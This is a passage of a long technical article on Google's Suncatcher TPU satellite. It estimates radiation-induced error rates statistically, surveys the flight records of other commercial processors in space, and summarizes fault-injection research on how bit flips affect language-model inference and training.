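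The team then spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems. *구글 첫 우주데이터센터 AI가 보낸 시 한편…"아래로는 푸른 구슬* (문, 2026) reports that the team finished these checks before testing machine-learning calculations. Press accounts don't list the checks. Operators usually check power, radio and steering first, and the equipment that uses the most electricity last. The delay also gives plastics and glues time to release trapped water and solvents before the electronics get hot.

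The first answer came in the last week of October. Beals announced it on 30 October as the project's "Hello World" milestone, named after the short program that beginners write to check that a computer runs their code. Google claims a first only for data-center TPUs. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) points out that Starcloud had already run Gemma in orbit on its Nvidia H100.

Google asked Gemma 4, the model on board, to write a haiku as a TPU orbiting the Earth, according to Thomas Claburn's report in The Register, which Stanciuc cites. Google sent the prompt while the satellite was passing over a ground station. The model wrote "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

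The poem reached the ground as the satellite flew over Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. A satellite in a near-polar orbit comes within range of Svalbard almost every time it circles the Earth, because it passes near both poles each time. A station near the equator would be in range only a few times a day.

The team then asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's own systems. Such reports are useful only if the software puts real sensor readings into the prompt. Otherwise, a language model can make up a plausible temperature, so engineers would rely on the raw readings.

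### What the haiku demonstrates

To produce the poem, the host computer had to start up and load the model's weights into a TPU's HBM. The TPU then had to carry out billions of multiplications, and the radio had to send back the result. A snapped connection at any of these stages would probably have kept the poem from reaching the ground. At least one TPU therefore still worked after the launch, along with its memory, power supply and host computer. Stanciuc reports that a Google spokesperson told TechCrunch the satellite was working normally.

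The poem also has the correct five, seven and five syllables, so the calculation can't have gone badly wrong. A small error could still have gone unnoticed. A language model chooses each piece of text by scoring every possible next piece, and if a score is slightly wrong, the same piece usually still scores highest. Even if an error had changed a word, nobody could tell from the poem alone, since many other haiku would have been equally acceptable. Google could check by running the same prompt with the same settings on an identical TPU on the ground.

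The answer is even weaker evidence about radiation because it took so little time to compute. If the calculation took ten seconds, a chip receiving 150 rad a year would have absorbed about 0.00005 rad. At the rate measured in the proton beam, the chance of a silent corruption would have been about one in 360,000. Even a chip a thousand times as sensitive would almost certainly have returned the same poem.

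It is unclear whether all four TPUs work. *Projekt Suncatcher* (Hüber, 2026) reports that Google has successfully put the satellite's TPUs into operation, and Information Age quotes Beals as saying that "our chips have officially earned their space wings". Both use the plural, but neither gives a number. The satellite can power only one TPU at a time, but Google can test them in turn and may already know whether all four work.

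Even if all four chips survived, the sample would be small. If each chip had a 50 percent chance of breaking during launch, all four would survive one time in 16. The chance of all four surviving falls below 5 percent only if each chip's chance of breaking exceeds 53 percent. The chips are also not independent tests, because they shared one rocket and one satellite, and any unusually mild vibration that day would have been mild for all of them.

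Information Age writes that engineers closely monitored how the equipment handled the launch, but it gives no readings. Google could learn more from the four TPUs by running each one at full speed and comparing its power use, temperature and memory errors with that chip's results from before the flight.

Information Age also writes that Google has "confirmed the viability" of large-scale AI data centers in space, which is a large overstatement. Such a data center would have to run many TPUs continuously and connect them across satellites, all at an acceptable cost, and this satellite can do none of these things.

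### What the satellite can measure

문 reports that Google will next check whether the TPUs compute stably and without data errors under the radiation and temperature changes in orbit. Google has not published a list of the satellite's instruments, but the computer can collect much of the evidence.

The most direct test for silent corruption is to run calculations whose correct results Google already knows. The team could run a set of prompts on a TPU on the ground, store the results on the satellite and have the host compare them with those from the TPU in orbit. Comparing the model's internal scores would catch more errors than comparing the finished text. Both TPUs would have to be the same generation and run the same compiled program, because rounding can make the total slightly different when the same numbers are added in a different order.

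A checksum can reveal many errors even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Suppose a TPU multiplies a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a table with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The result has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its columns add up to 62 and 72. The host can calculate those totals separately by multiplying the first table's column totals, 4 and 6, by the second table, which gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If a particle changes the 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 and no longer matches the host's total of 62.

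This check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, especially for large tables. It would let Google look for errors during ordinary use of the model as well as during special tests. Because the numbers are rounded, the two totals never match exactly, so the software has to allow a small difference and misses very small errors.

Errors in the stored weights are easier to find. The TPU can read all its HBM in about a fiftieth of a second, so it could check the weights against a checksum many times during a session. A mismatch would show that the memory had changed without triggering an error report. If the weights were intact but the output was wrong, the fault probably arose in the logic or the on-chip SRAM.

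The HBM should report errors it can't correct, but as in the beam tests, the manufacturer's reporting threshold may keep it from reporting most of those it corrects. Servers commonly use error-correcting memory, and their operating systems can usually log each correction. If the satellite's host has such memory, its log would record many more particle strikes than the TPUs will. The corrected errors would do no harm, and their number would show how the radiation varies along the orbit.

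Spacecraft often have a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when the computer stops sending a regular signal. These resets are simple to count but harder to explain, because a software bug or a dip in the supply voltage can crash a computer, as can radiation. Google could run a copy of the satellite's computer on the ground with the same software and sequence of prompts. If the copy crashed at the same point, radiation would be an unlikely cause.

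Engineers need the temperatures of the chip and the radiator, along with the chip's power use. Dividing the temperature difference by the power gives the thermal resistance, a measure of how hard it is for heat to get out. A chip that uses 500 watts and runs 22 °C hotter than its radiator has a thermal resistance of 0.044 °C per watt. If the difference grew to 30 °C at the same power, the resistance would be 0.060 °C per watt, and the engineers would know that a joint or heat pipe had deteriorated. Every sufficiently long burst gives a new reading, so they would not have to wait for a rare event to find out. Information Age describes pumped fluid loops as well as heat pipes on the satellite. If the satellite has these loops, the pumps' speed and power use would also be worth recording.

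None of the press reports mentions a dosimeter. Without one, Google would have to calculate the dose from the orbit and the shielding, and it could not tell an unusually sensitive chip from an unusually high dose. Published accounts also leave the orbit's height uncertain. Information Age gives 800 kilometers, but it also reports dozens of TPUs per satellite, and this one has four. Earlier Transporter missions released most of their satellites at roughly 500 to 600 kilometers. The US military publishes tracking data for most satellites, so the height should be easy to check.

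A record of where each fault happened would help identify its cause. Radiation faults should cluster in the South Atlantic Anomaly, while heat faults should come late in a burst, wherever the satellite is.

Even two faults could help show whether radiation is causing errors, if Google knows where the satellite was when each occurred. Suppose the TPU does 10 percent of its computing inside the South Atlantic Anomaly. If the faults were unrelated to radiation, the chance of both occurring there would be 10 percent of 10 percent, or one in a hundred. Two faults there would therefore point strongly to radiation, but they would be far too few to measure how often it causes errors.

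### How many errors a year should bring

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated a dose of 150 rad a year behind thick shielding. If that rate applies to this satellite, its TPUs will absorb a fifth of the dose planned for a five-year mission each year. That yearly dose is 7.5 percent of the 2,000 rad at which the HBM began to show irregularities in the beam tests, and 1 percent of the highest dose that a chip survived in those tests. All four chips absorb radiation whether or not they are running.

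A particle can silently corrupt a calculation only while the chip is computing, so the expected number of errors depends on how often Google runs the TPUs, which it has not announced. Heat and power limit each burst of computing to about 20 minutes. A satellite in low orbit completes about 15 orbits a day, so one burst per orbit would give five hours of computing a day, or 21 percent of the time. The running TPU would absorb about 31 rad a year during those hours. With only one burst a day, it would absorb about 2 rad a year while running.

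Dividing these doses by the average dose per event in the beam gives the expected number of events in a year.

| Event | Dose per event in the beam | 15 bursts a day | One burst a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption | 17 rad | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

These totals are the same whether Google uses one TPU throughout or divides the bursts among all four, provided the chips are equally sensitive. The calculation also assumes that the chips in orbit respond like the Trillium chips in the beam, that the TPU computes for the full 20 minutes, and that the software detects every error. Time spent loading the model and waiting for prompts would reduce the actual total.

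The host may run for longer than the TPUs. Based on the beam results, the expected number of interrupts from its processor and memory together is about 0.7 if it stays on all year, or about 0.15 if it runs only during 15 daily bursts. The satellite's host may differ from the AMD server in the beam test, which would change both figures.

Random events do not arrive on schedule, so the actual count may differ a good deal from the average. The Poisson distribution describes how counts vary when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is μ, the chance of seeing no events is:

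P(0) = e^(−μ)

With an average of 1.8 silent corruptions a year, the chance of a year without any is about 16 percent. With one burst a day, it rises to 88 percent. A host that runs all year has about a 50 percent chance of avoiding a radiation interrupt. An error-free year would therefore be ordinary even if the beam tests were exactly right.

### The rule of three

A year without errors would still set an upper limit on the error rate. Statisticians often calculate this limit with the rule of three. If the average number of events is 3, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. An experiment that finds no events therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the average for an experiment of that size is below 3.

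With 15 bursts a day, the satellite's experiment covers a dose of 31 rad. Seeing no silent corruptions would rule out rates above 3 per 31 rad, or about one per 10 rad. A rate 60 percent higher than the one per 17 rad measured in the beam tests would still be possible. With one burst a day, the limit would be about one silent corruption per 0.7 rad, roughly 25 times the beam rate.

The TPUs would have to receive about 51 rad while computing, without an error, to show that the true error rate is lower than the beam rate. That would take 20 months at 15 bursts a day, longer than Google hopes to run the satellite.

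A few errors would also leave the error rate uncertain. If the satellite recorded two silent corruptions over a dose of 31 rad, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate would run from about one per 130 rad to one per 4 rad, a 30-fold range.

The flight would be better at detecting a much higher error rate. Suppose Google treats five or more silent corruptions as a warning that the true rate is higher than the beam tests indicated. The table gives the chance of that result for several true rates, assuming 15 bursts a day for a year.

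| True rate compared with the beam | Average number of errors | Chance of none | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.9 | 40% | 0.3% |
| The same | 1.8 | 16% | 4% |
| Double | 3.7 | 2.5% | 31% |
| Five times | 9.2 | 0.01% | 95% |

Google would probably miss a doubling of the error rate, which matters because differences in proton energy between the beam and the orbit could plausibly change the rate by about that much. It would almost certainly notice a fivefold increase. At only one burst a day, even a tenfold increase would produce 1.2 errors on average, with a 29 percent chance of seeing none.

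Narrowing the uncertainty to about 10 percent would require counting 100 errors, which would take 54 years at 15 bursts of computing a day. The weakest beam that Google used in California could deliver the same 1,700 rad in about 14 hours. An accelerator is therefore far better for counting errors, but the satellite exposes the chips to the real mixture of particles in orbit, including heavy cosmic rays that the proton beam did not contain.

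### How timing and altitude change the odds

The averages above apply if Google spreads its bursts evenly around the orbit. It could learn more by running them in the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the dose rate is higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellite spends 10 percent of its time in this region and receives 80 percent of its dose there. The dose rate inside would then be eight times the average. One 20-minute burst a day inside the region would expose the running TPU to about 17 rad in a year, enough for one silent corruption on average. Daily bursts at random times would cause an average of 0.12 corruptions a year. The real gain would be smaller, because some passes through the region last less than 20 minutes.

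An operator who wants reliable answers would instead run the bursts outside the region. If Google moved all 15 daily bursts there, the expected number of silent corruptions would fall from 1.8 to 0.4. A low error count would then partly reflect scheduling. Anyone comparing the flight with the beam tests would need to know when each burst took place and how long the chip was computing.

A solar storm could also provide useful data, because the satellite passes over the poles, where it is exposed to solar protons. If Google kept a TPU running during a strong storm, engineers might see more errors in a few days than in the rest of the year. But they might prefer to switch the computer off, since the storm would also endanger the satellite's other electronics.

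Altitude affects the results in a similar way. For an 800-kilometer orbit, Sinclair and Dyer calculate a dose of about 510 rad a year behind 10 millimeters of aluminum. If the satellite flies at that altitude, as Information Age reports, and has that much shielding, a TPU run in 15 bursts a day would receive about 106 rad a year while running and produce about six silent corruptions. A year with none would be strong evidence that the beam tests had overestimated the rate, provided the dose estimate was right. The actual dose would probably be lower, because Sinclair and Dyer used cautious assumptions.

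### Surprises the flight could reveal or miss

The flight is a good test for problems that show up in nearly every burst. If the launch loosened a heat sink, the chip would run too hot from the beginning. If the heat pipes carry less heat in weightlessness than on the ground, the temperature readings should show it within a few sessions. A power supply that can't keep its voltage steady when a TPU suddenly starts work should also be detectable within a few sessions. Stanciuc reported on 1 November that the heat and radiation tests were still to come, but the bursts that produced the haiku and limericks should already have given Google some temperature data.

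Orbit also combines stresses that engineers usually test one at a time. Google had not published results from any test in which a TPU was vibrated and then repeatedly heated while running. Running the chips in bursts for several months after launch would be such a test. To compare the four chips, Google could give one most of the work and leave another almost unused. If only the busy chip deteriorated, repeated heating would be a likelier cause than the radiation dose, which both had absorbed.

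Memory problems within the first year would be surprising, because the calculated dose by then should still be far below the level at which the HBM had problems in the beam. Early deterioration could mean that the satellite's shielding is thinner than Google's calculation assumed or that the memory varies between production batches. Heat or launch damage could also cause it, so Google would have to compare the chips and check the dose before attributing the problems to radiation.

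Rare failures are much harder to detect. The beam tests suggest that the TPU has less than a 1 percent chance of crashing from a proton strike during the year. A year without such a crash would rule out only crash rates more than about 500 times the rate found in the beam tests. The satellite's TPU will also compute only in bursts totaling at most 76 days, whereas one in a future data center would run continuously for five years.

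Destructive latch-up, in which a particle triggers a damaging short circuit, could easily go unseen for the same reason. It happens only in a chip that is switched on. If it destroyed half of all TPUs during five years of continuous use, it would be a serious problem for a data center that nobody can repair. At that rate, this satellite would still have about a 97 percent chance of completing its year without losing a chip to latch-up.

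## Flight records of other commercial processors

The American startup Starcloud put a data-center AI chip in orbit before Suncatcher. Its 60-kilogram satellite, Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100. Smaller unhardened processors have worked in space for years, including those in servers on the International Space Station and a phone chip on Mars. Their operators have published very little about how often the chips malfunctioned, though they have published a good deal about what the chips were used for.

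### Starcloud-1 and its H100

Of the chips known to have flown, the H100 is the most like a TPU. Its main die measures 814 square millimeters, close to the largest that chip factories can make, and it shares its package with 80 gigabytes of HBM. According to Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*, Starcloud-1, which carried the H100, launched on a Falcon 9 rideshare mission, as Suncatcher's satellite did.

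Starcloud says on its website that in December 2025 the satellite ran a version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and trained nanoGPT, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. Information Age reports that the Google model was Gemma, which is more plausible because Google publishes Gemma's weights but not Gemini's. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that the H100 also analyzed radar images, and claims that the company was the first to train a model in space.

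Other satellites trained models in orbit before Starcloud's did. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image model on a small Nvidia GPU in orbit in August 2025, and lists earlier satellites that trained models on weaker chips. Starcloud claims on its website only to have been the first to train a large language model in orbit, which is consistent with that list.

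The training may have taken very little time. The notes to a podcast interview with Johnston, AI Outcomes' *Ep36 First GPU trains & inferences in space!* (2025), mention a "Shakespeare LLM". Karpathy's smallest nanoGPT example trains a model to imitate Shakespeare one letter at a time, which takes about three minutes on an A100, an older GPU. If Starcloud ran that example, radiation was almost certain not to disrupt it. A Trillium chip computing for three minutes at Google's calculated dose rate would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a silent corruption.

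The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* described the H100 as operating in spring 2026, about five months after launch. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud has "an enormous amount of telemetry" on how the chip behaves, but the company does not appear to have published any error counts.

The closest thing to a fault record for Starcloud's H100 is a claim by Burke (2026), an industry analyst who is enthusiastic about the company. In *Will Starcloud’s Orbital Data Centers Solve NVIDIA’s Terrestrial Energy Crisis?*, Burke writes that the chip ran models "without a single restart failure from the chip itself", but gives no data. The phrase could mean that the chip never crashed, or that it crashed and always restarted. It may also exclude crashes that began in the host computer, which were far more common than TPU crashes in Google's beam tests. The claim does not cover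 wrong answers that caused no crash.

Starcloud probably has better data than this, because Nvidia's data-center GPUs count corrected and uncorrectable memory errors separately. Its H100 should therefore have recorded the ratio of the two, which Google could not measure in Trillium's HBM.

Two figures from the company suggest that the H100 could not run for long at a time. SpaceNews describes the next satellite, Starcloud-2, as an 8-kilowatt spacecraft, and Payload reports that it should generate 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1. Starcloud-1 would therefore generate about 80 watts. The plug-in version of the H100 draws up to 350 watts, so it could run at full power less than a quarter of the time, even if the rest of the satellite used no electricity.

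On that schedule, a Trillium chip at Google's calculated dose rate would absorb about 14 rad while computing over five months, and would have about a 43 percent chance of no silent corruption. So even if the H100 had no silent corruption, that would not show that it is less sensitive than a TPU.

The orbits also differ. *Orbital elements of STARCLOUD-1*, a page of tracking data, shows that in February 2026 the satellite circled the Earth 15.2 times a day, which puts it about 500 kilometers up. Its orbit is tilted 45.4 degrees to the equator, so it stays between 45.4 degrees north and south. Like Suncatcher's satellite, it encounters trapped protons when it crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly. But it avoids the polar regions, where solar protons and heavy cosmic rays get through most easily. Heavy ions are the particles most likely to trigger latch-up, so the H100's survival is weaker evidence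 about latch-up than about the effects of protons.

According to the AI Outcomes notes, Starcloud submerged the H100's motherboard in heat-storing wax. Wax also stops particle radiation. A 3-centimeter layer has about the same mass per square centimeter as 10 millimeters of aluminum, and it stops protons somewhat better because it is rich in hydrogen. The chip could therefore be better protected than the satellite's small size suggests.

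Starcloud has also tested chips on the ground. Johnston told SpaceNews that the company had run three rounds of proton tests at a cyclotron in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one round of heavy-ion tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and that it uses the results to choose its shielding and software. Starcloud does not appear to have published the heavy-ion results, which would be especially useful to other operators because Google reported no such test of Trillium.

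Google's claim to the first AI response from a data-center TPU in orbit is correct as worded, but it is a first only for one company's product line. Starcloud's H100 had answered prompts in orbit about ten months earlier, and Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* reports Starcloud's claim to the first data-center-class GPU in orbit. Google's claim also needs the qualifier "data-center", because NASA sent Google's much smaller Edge TPUs to the space station in 2023. The engineering value of Google's result is that a second design of large accelerator with HBM has now worked in orbit.

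### Chinese computing satellites

China has put more computing satellites into orbit than Starcloud or Google. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 operational satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. The constellation's developers say each satellite can perform 744 trillion operations a second. This may not be comparable with Trillium's 918 trillion, which is for 16-bit numbers, because manufacturers often quote figures for 8-bit or even smaller numbers, which are easier to multiply. Twelve satellites would be a useful sample if the operators published the type of chip, the hours of computing and the number of faults.

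Li and colleagues report that temperature and available energy limited how much computing was possible on BUPT-1, another Chinese satellite with commercial computers. They also ran a model that answers questions about images, but it had to stop when the hardware became too hot.

Such a stop does no damage, but it can waste work. While a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the text so far to avoid recalculating them for each new word. If the computer shuts down without saving them, the model must start again or rebuild them from the text. Li and colleagues conclude that recovering these results should be a basic function of a satellite's software. Suncatcher's TPUs run in short bursts, so the same problem arises whenever a task outlasts a burst.

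### Small AI chips in near-polar orbits

Earth-observation satellites have carried small AI chips since 2020. They mostly fly in near-polar orbits, so their radiation is closer to Suncatcher's than Starcloud-1's is. The first was Φ-sat-1, a European Space Agency mission. It used an Intel Myriad 2, a chip for processing images on a watt or two of power, to discard cloudy photographs so that the satellite did not waste radio time on them. Lupu and colleagues list it among many later flights, including these:

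| Satellite | Launch | AI chip | Work in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ-sat-1 | September 2020 | Intel Myriad 2 | Detecting clouds |
| SE-Z | July 2021 | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Processing images |
| ION SCV004 | January 2022 | Intel Myriad X | Training a cloud detector |
| SE-1 | January 2023 | Nvidia Xavier NX | Running a trained model |
| Φ-sat-2 | August 2024 | Intel Myriad 2 | Processing images |
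| Pelican-2 | January 2025 | Nvidia Jetson | Analyzing images |

Pelican-2 belongs to Planet, so Google's partner had experience with an unhardened Nvidia computer before Suncatcher flew.

Lupu and colleagues flew an Nvidia Jetson TX2 NX on a satellite about the size of a large shoebox, in a sun-synchronous orbit at about 500 kilometers. The module is smaller than a credit card and has a GPU and 4 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Over about a year, they ran 12 experiments on the satellite. They trained a model to find the Moon in infrared images, then used its output to steer the satellite until it pointed at the Moon.

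They stored their files with OpenZFS, free software that uses a checksum for each block of data to detect changes. They found no corrupted files after 6 months or after 12. This is reasonable evidence that a commercial solid-state drive, whose flash memory holds its contents without power, can keep data intact for a year in a near-polar orbit.

It is much weaker evidence about computing. The drive was switched on for only about 45 hours in total, and the researchers did not check the GPU's arithmetic separately. A Trillium chip that computed for 45 hours at Google's calculated dose rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a silent corruption. The satellite's thinner walls would add few errors because they would mainly let in more electrons.

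The flight is more informative about temperature changes. The satellite spends about 30 percent of each 94-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, so it went through roughly 5,600 eclipses in a year, compared with about 1,300 for Suncatcher's orbit. Lupu and colleagues attached the Jetson to the satellite's wall to carry away its heat, and it was still usable after a year. But the module uses at most about 15 watts, and its small chip package strains the solder less than a TPU's would.

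### Servers on the space station

The longest test of ordinary servers took place inside the International Space Station. The American company HPE sent its first Spaceborne Computer there in August 2017, and it returned to Earth in June 2019. It consisted of two commercial servers in a water-cooled case, and HPE ran identical servers on the ground for comparison. Li and colleagues cite the computer and its successor, Spaceborne Computer-2, as evidence that general-purpose computers can work in space.

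The processors kept working, but nine of the 20 solid-state drives failed. Accumulated radiation is an unlikely cause, because the dose inside the station is roughly 10 rad a year and the drives absorbed less than 20 rad, far too little to wear out flash memory. More likely causes are a particle that upset a drive's control chip or a sudden loss of power, which can damage the index a drive uses to find its data. The failures matter for Suncatcher because a satellite has to store the model's weights between bursts. If every copy is lost, a working TPU can't run the model until Google sends the weights up again.

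HPE relied on software instead of extra shielding. The software monitored readings such as temperature, power use and memory errors. When a reading left its normal range, the software slowed the servers or left them idle until conditions improved. Slowing the servers directly reduces heat and power use, but it helps less against radiation, because a particle does its damage before software can respond. Pausing them can still help when radiation stays high for minutes or days, as it does in the South Atlantic Anomaly or during a solar storm.

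The station is a much milder environment for a computer than Suncatcher's orbit. It flies at about 400 kilometers, below most of the trapped protons, and stays within about 52 degrees of the equator. Its hull and equipment provide substantial shielding. The servers were also surrounded by cabin air and cooled by the station's water, and astronauts could reach them. In nearly two years, the servers absorbed about as much radiation as Google expects a TPU in orbit to absorb in six weeks.

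### The phone processor on Mars

The best-known commercial processor flown in space is probably the Snapdragon 801, a smartphone chip in NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity. Lupu and colleagues contrast it with the radiation-hardened RAD750 in Perseverance, the rover that carried Ingenuity to Mars. The RAD750 runs at 200 megahertz and has 256 megabytes of memory. The Snapdragon has four cores that run at more than 2 gigahertz, and the helicopter needed that speed to work out its position from camera images many times a second.

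NASA planned up to five flights for its Ingenuity Mars helicopter, which made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024. Damaged rotor blades ended its flying, but its computer still worked afterward.

The Snapdragon succeeded partly because of how NASA's engineers used it. It handled navigation, while two automotive microcontrollers controlled the rotors, and a radiation-tolerant chip could switch from one microcontroller to the other if the first malfunctioned. The satellite that Lupu and colleagues used similarly pairs its Jetson with a radiation-tolerant microcontroller. The low speed of radiation-tolerant chips hardly matters in this role, because supervising other processors takes little computing power.

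Mars also exposed the Snapdragon to relatively little radiation. The planet has no radiation belts, and its thin atmosphere and the ground block some cosmic rays. A detector on the Curiosity rover measured about 0.05 rad a day on the way to Mars and about 0.02 rad a day on the surface. At those rates, Ingenuity absorbed about 30 rad from launch to its last flight, a dose that Google expects a TPU to absorb in ten weeks. Ingenuity's 72 flights lasted little more than two hours in total, so there was little time for an error to cause a crash.

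### Failures that go unpublished

The published record probably makes unhardened chips look more reliable than they are. Lupu and colleagues compiled their list from public information and organized it by what each mission achieved, with no column for faults. A satellite whose AI chip failed before producing anything would be unlikely to appear on the list.

Suppose 20 satellites carry the same chip, and 8 of the chips fail within a year. If only the operators of the 12 working chips publish, the published record will contain 12 successes and no failures. A reader who treated those 12 as a fair sample would conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of failure in a year is below 22 percent, when in fact 40 percent of the chips failed.

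Companies have commercial reasons to stay silent, because investors and customers might react badly to an error count, even one that engineers would consider normal. Starcloud, for example, raised $170 million in spring 2026, and Payload reported that Starcloud's experience in orbit set it apart from other startups. Universities and space agencies have less to lose, but they still find it easier to publish a success than a fault that nobody can explain. When a small satellite stops transmitting, its operators often can't tell whether the computer, the radio or the power supply failed.

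Short reports cause a milder version of the same problem, because announcements usually come at launch or soon after the first result, when little has had time to go wrong. For example, ESA's *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite* (2026) announced the launch of STERNA, a Belgian computer for AI, to a sun-synchronous orbit on 31 March 2026. A later report of its hours of computing and any faults would be more useful to other engineers, even if there were none.

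### How much carries over to a TPU

Small chips have less area for particles to hit. A phone processor is typically around 100 square millimeters, and an H100's main die alone would have about eight times as many errors if it were equally sensitive per square millimeter. Trillium has 32 gigabytes of HBM, eight times the Jetson's memory, and a single steeply angled particle could pass through several dies in a stack. Most of the small chips are also older designs. An error rate for a Myriad 2 or a Snapdragon would therefore be a poor basis for predicting a TPU's, and the operators have not published one.

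The small chips do support the more modest conclusion that unhardened electronics can survive launch and remain usable for a year or more in near-polar orbits, provided that something can restart them and they don't have to run all the time. Judging by the space station's drives, storage may fail before the processor does.

The flight evidence for large accelerators comes from one H100 and at least one TPU. Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, noted in comments to the US communications regulator that Starcloud had launched a single demonstration satellite. If chips fail at a constant average rate, five months of operation by one chip rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only average lifetimes shorter than about seven weeks. The H100's survival therefore makes it unlikely that such chips commonly fail soon after reaching its orbit. However, it is compatible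 with a typical lifetime of six months, whereas Google plans for five years.

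## Experiments on how bit errors affect AI models

Operators have published almost no error counts for AI chips in orbit, so engineers rely on ground experiments to learn what such errors do to a model. In one method, fault injection, researchers flip bits while a model runs. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a tool that flips bits inside a GPU as it executes instructions, either at random or in a chosen type of instruction or bit position. Other researchers study defective data-center chips that return wrong results without warning. Researchers have found that most errors have little effect, but a few ruin the whole calculation.

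### Why the position of a bit matters

TPUs do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent and seven hold a fraction:

x = (−1)^s · 2^(E−127) · (1 + F/128)

Here s is the sign bit, E is the exponent read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and F is the fraction read as a whole number from 0 to 127. A weight of 0.75 equals 2⁻¹ × 1.5, so E is 126 and F is 64. The weight is stored as 0 01111110 1000000.

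Flipping the last fraction bit raises F to 65 and the weight to about 0.754, a change of half a percent. Flipping the first exponent bit raises E to 254 and the weight to about 2.6 × 10³⁸. A number that large swamps all the other terms in any sum that includes it. The remaining 14 flips are much milder, because they reverse the sign, shrink the weight or at most double it.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for exponent bits, numbered from 0 on the right. Flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸. That bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, including most of a model's weights, so flipping it nearly always makes the number enormous.

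Float16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, so a flip in the top one multiplies a small number by 65,536. This is still harmful but far less extreme.

### Single flips during inference

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. They used 13 tests of reasoning, languages, math and programming, and ran each question ten times with the flip in a random place. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning and 5 on math and programming. Every run had a flip, so most flips did not change whether the answer was right.

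As expected from the number format, the effect of a flip depended on the bit's position. In tests using float16, Microsoft's Phi model answered 84 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without faults. With flips in the top exponent bit, it scored 63 percent, not far above guessing. Flips in any other position left it above 80 percent. When Huang and colleagues compared formats, whole-number formats recovered from errors best, followed by float16 and float32, with bfloat16 last.

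The effect of a fault also depends on which layer it hits. A language model passes its numbers through a stack of similar layers, which repeatedly rescale them to a standard size and mix them with undamaged values, so an error in an early layer can fade before it reaches the output. On science questions, Phi scored 85 percent without faults, 81 to 82 percent with faults in any of its first 29 layers, and about 80 percent with faults in the last three. Within the last layer, the most fragile step was a multiplication that reduces a long list of numbers to a shorter one, which concentrates the error. Faults there cut Phi's score on the yes-or-no questions from 84 to 77 percent.

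A flipped bit in a weight can do more harm than a single wrong calculation because it causes an error every time the chip reads that weight. On a programming test, the three models averaged 42.4 percent without faults, 40.2 percent with a calculation error while processing the prompt, and 38.2 percent with a flipped bit in a weight. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, so the errors that remain in weights are more likely to involve several flips at once. Phi averaged 64.0 percent over all 13 tests with one flip in a weight and 61.9 percent with two flips in the same weight.

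A temporary error usually affects only one answer, because the next prompt starts with fresh data. Within an answer, the error can spread, because the model generates each word from the earlier ones. A wrong number early in a math solution can make every later step wrong. In a multiple-choice test, however, faults that occur after the model has chosen its letter don't affect the result.

Google's estimate of one bad inference in 3 million counts errors in the calculation, so users would probably find a smaller share of answers wrong. The difference is hard to estimate because Huang and colleagues flipped single bits, whereas one particle can corrupt a whole block of values.

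### How an error spreads during training

In training, a model predicts some text, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions were. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process with new text, often hundreds of thousands of times.

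In large training runs, an error in the weights carries into every later step and also spreads from chip to chip. Many chips hold copies of the same model and process different text, then average their gradients to keep the copies identical. Every copy applies the same average, including any error in it.

Averaging gradients across chips dilutes small errors. If 2,592 chips each held a copy of the model and one mistakenly doubled a gradient value, the average would change by only about 0.04 percent. But if a flipped exponent bit turned a value of 0.001 into 3.4 × 10³⁵, the average would still be about 10³².

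Most training software limits such damage by clipping, which scales the whole gradient down if its total size exceeds a set limit. The software squares every value to find the total size. The square of 10³² is too large for the usual 32-bit format, so the software computes the size as infinity and scales the gradient to zero. One bad value can therefore cancel the work of thousands of chips for that step, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

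They tested the effects of errors on a single GPU, by flipping bits in matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss, and errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors made while the model was predicting text. In one experiment, they flipped the same high exponent bit in one sensitive multiplication at different rates:

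| Training steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

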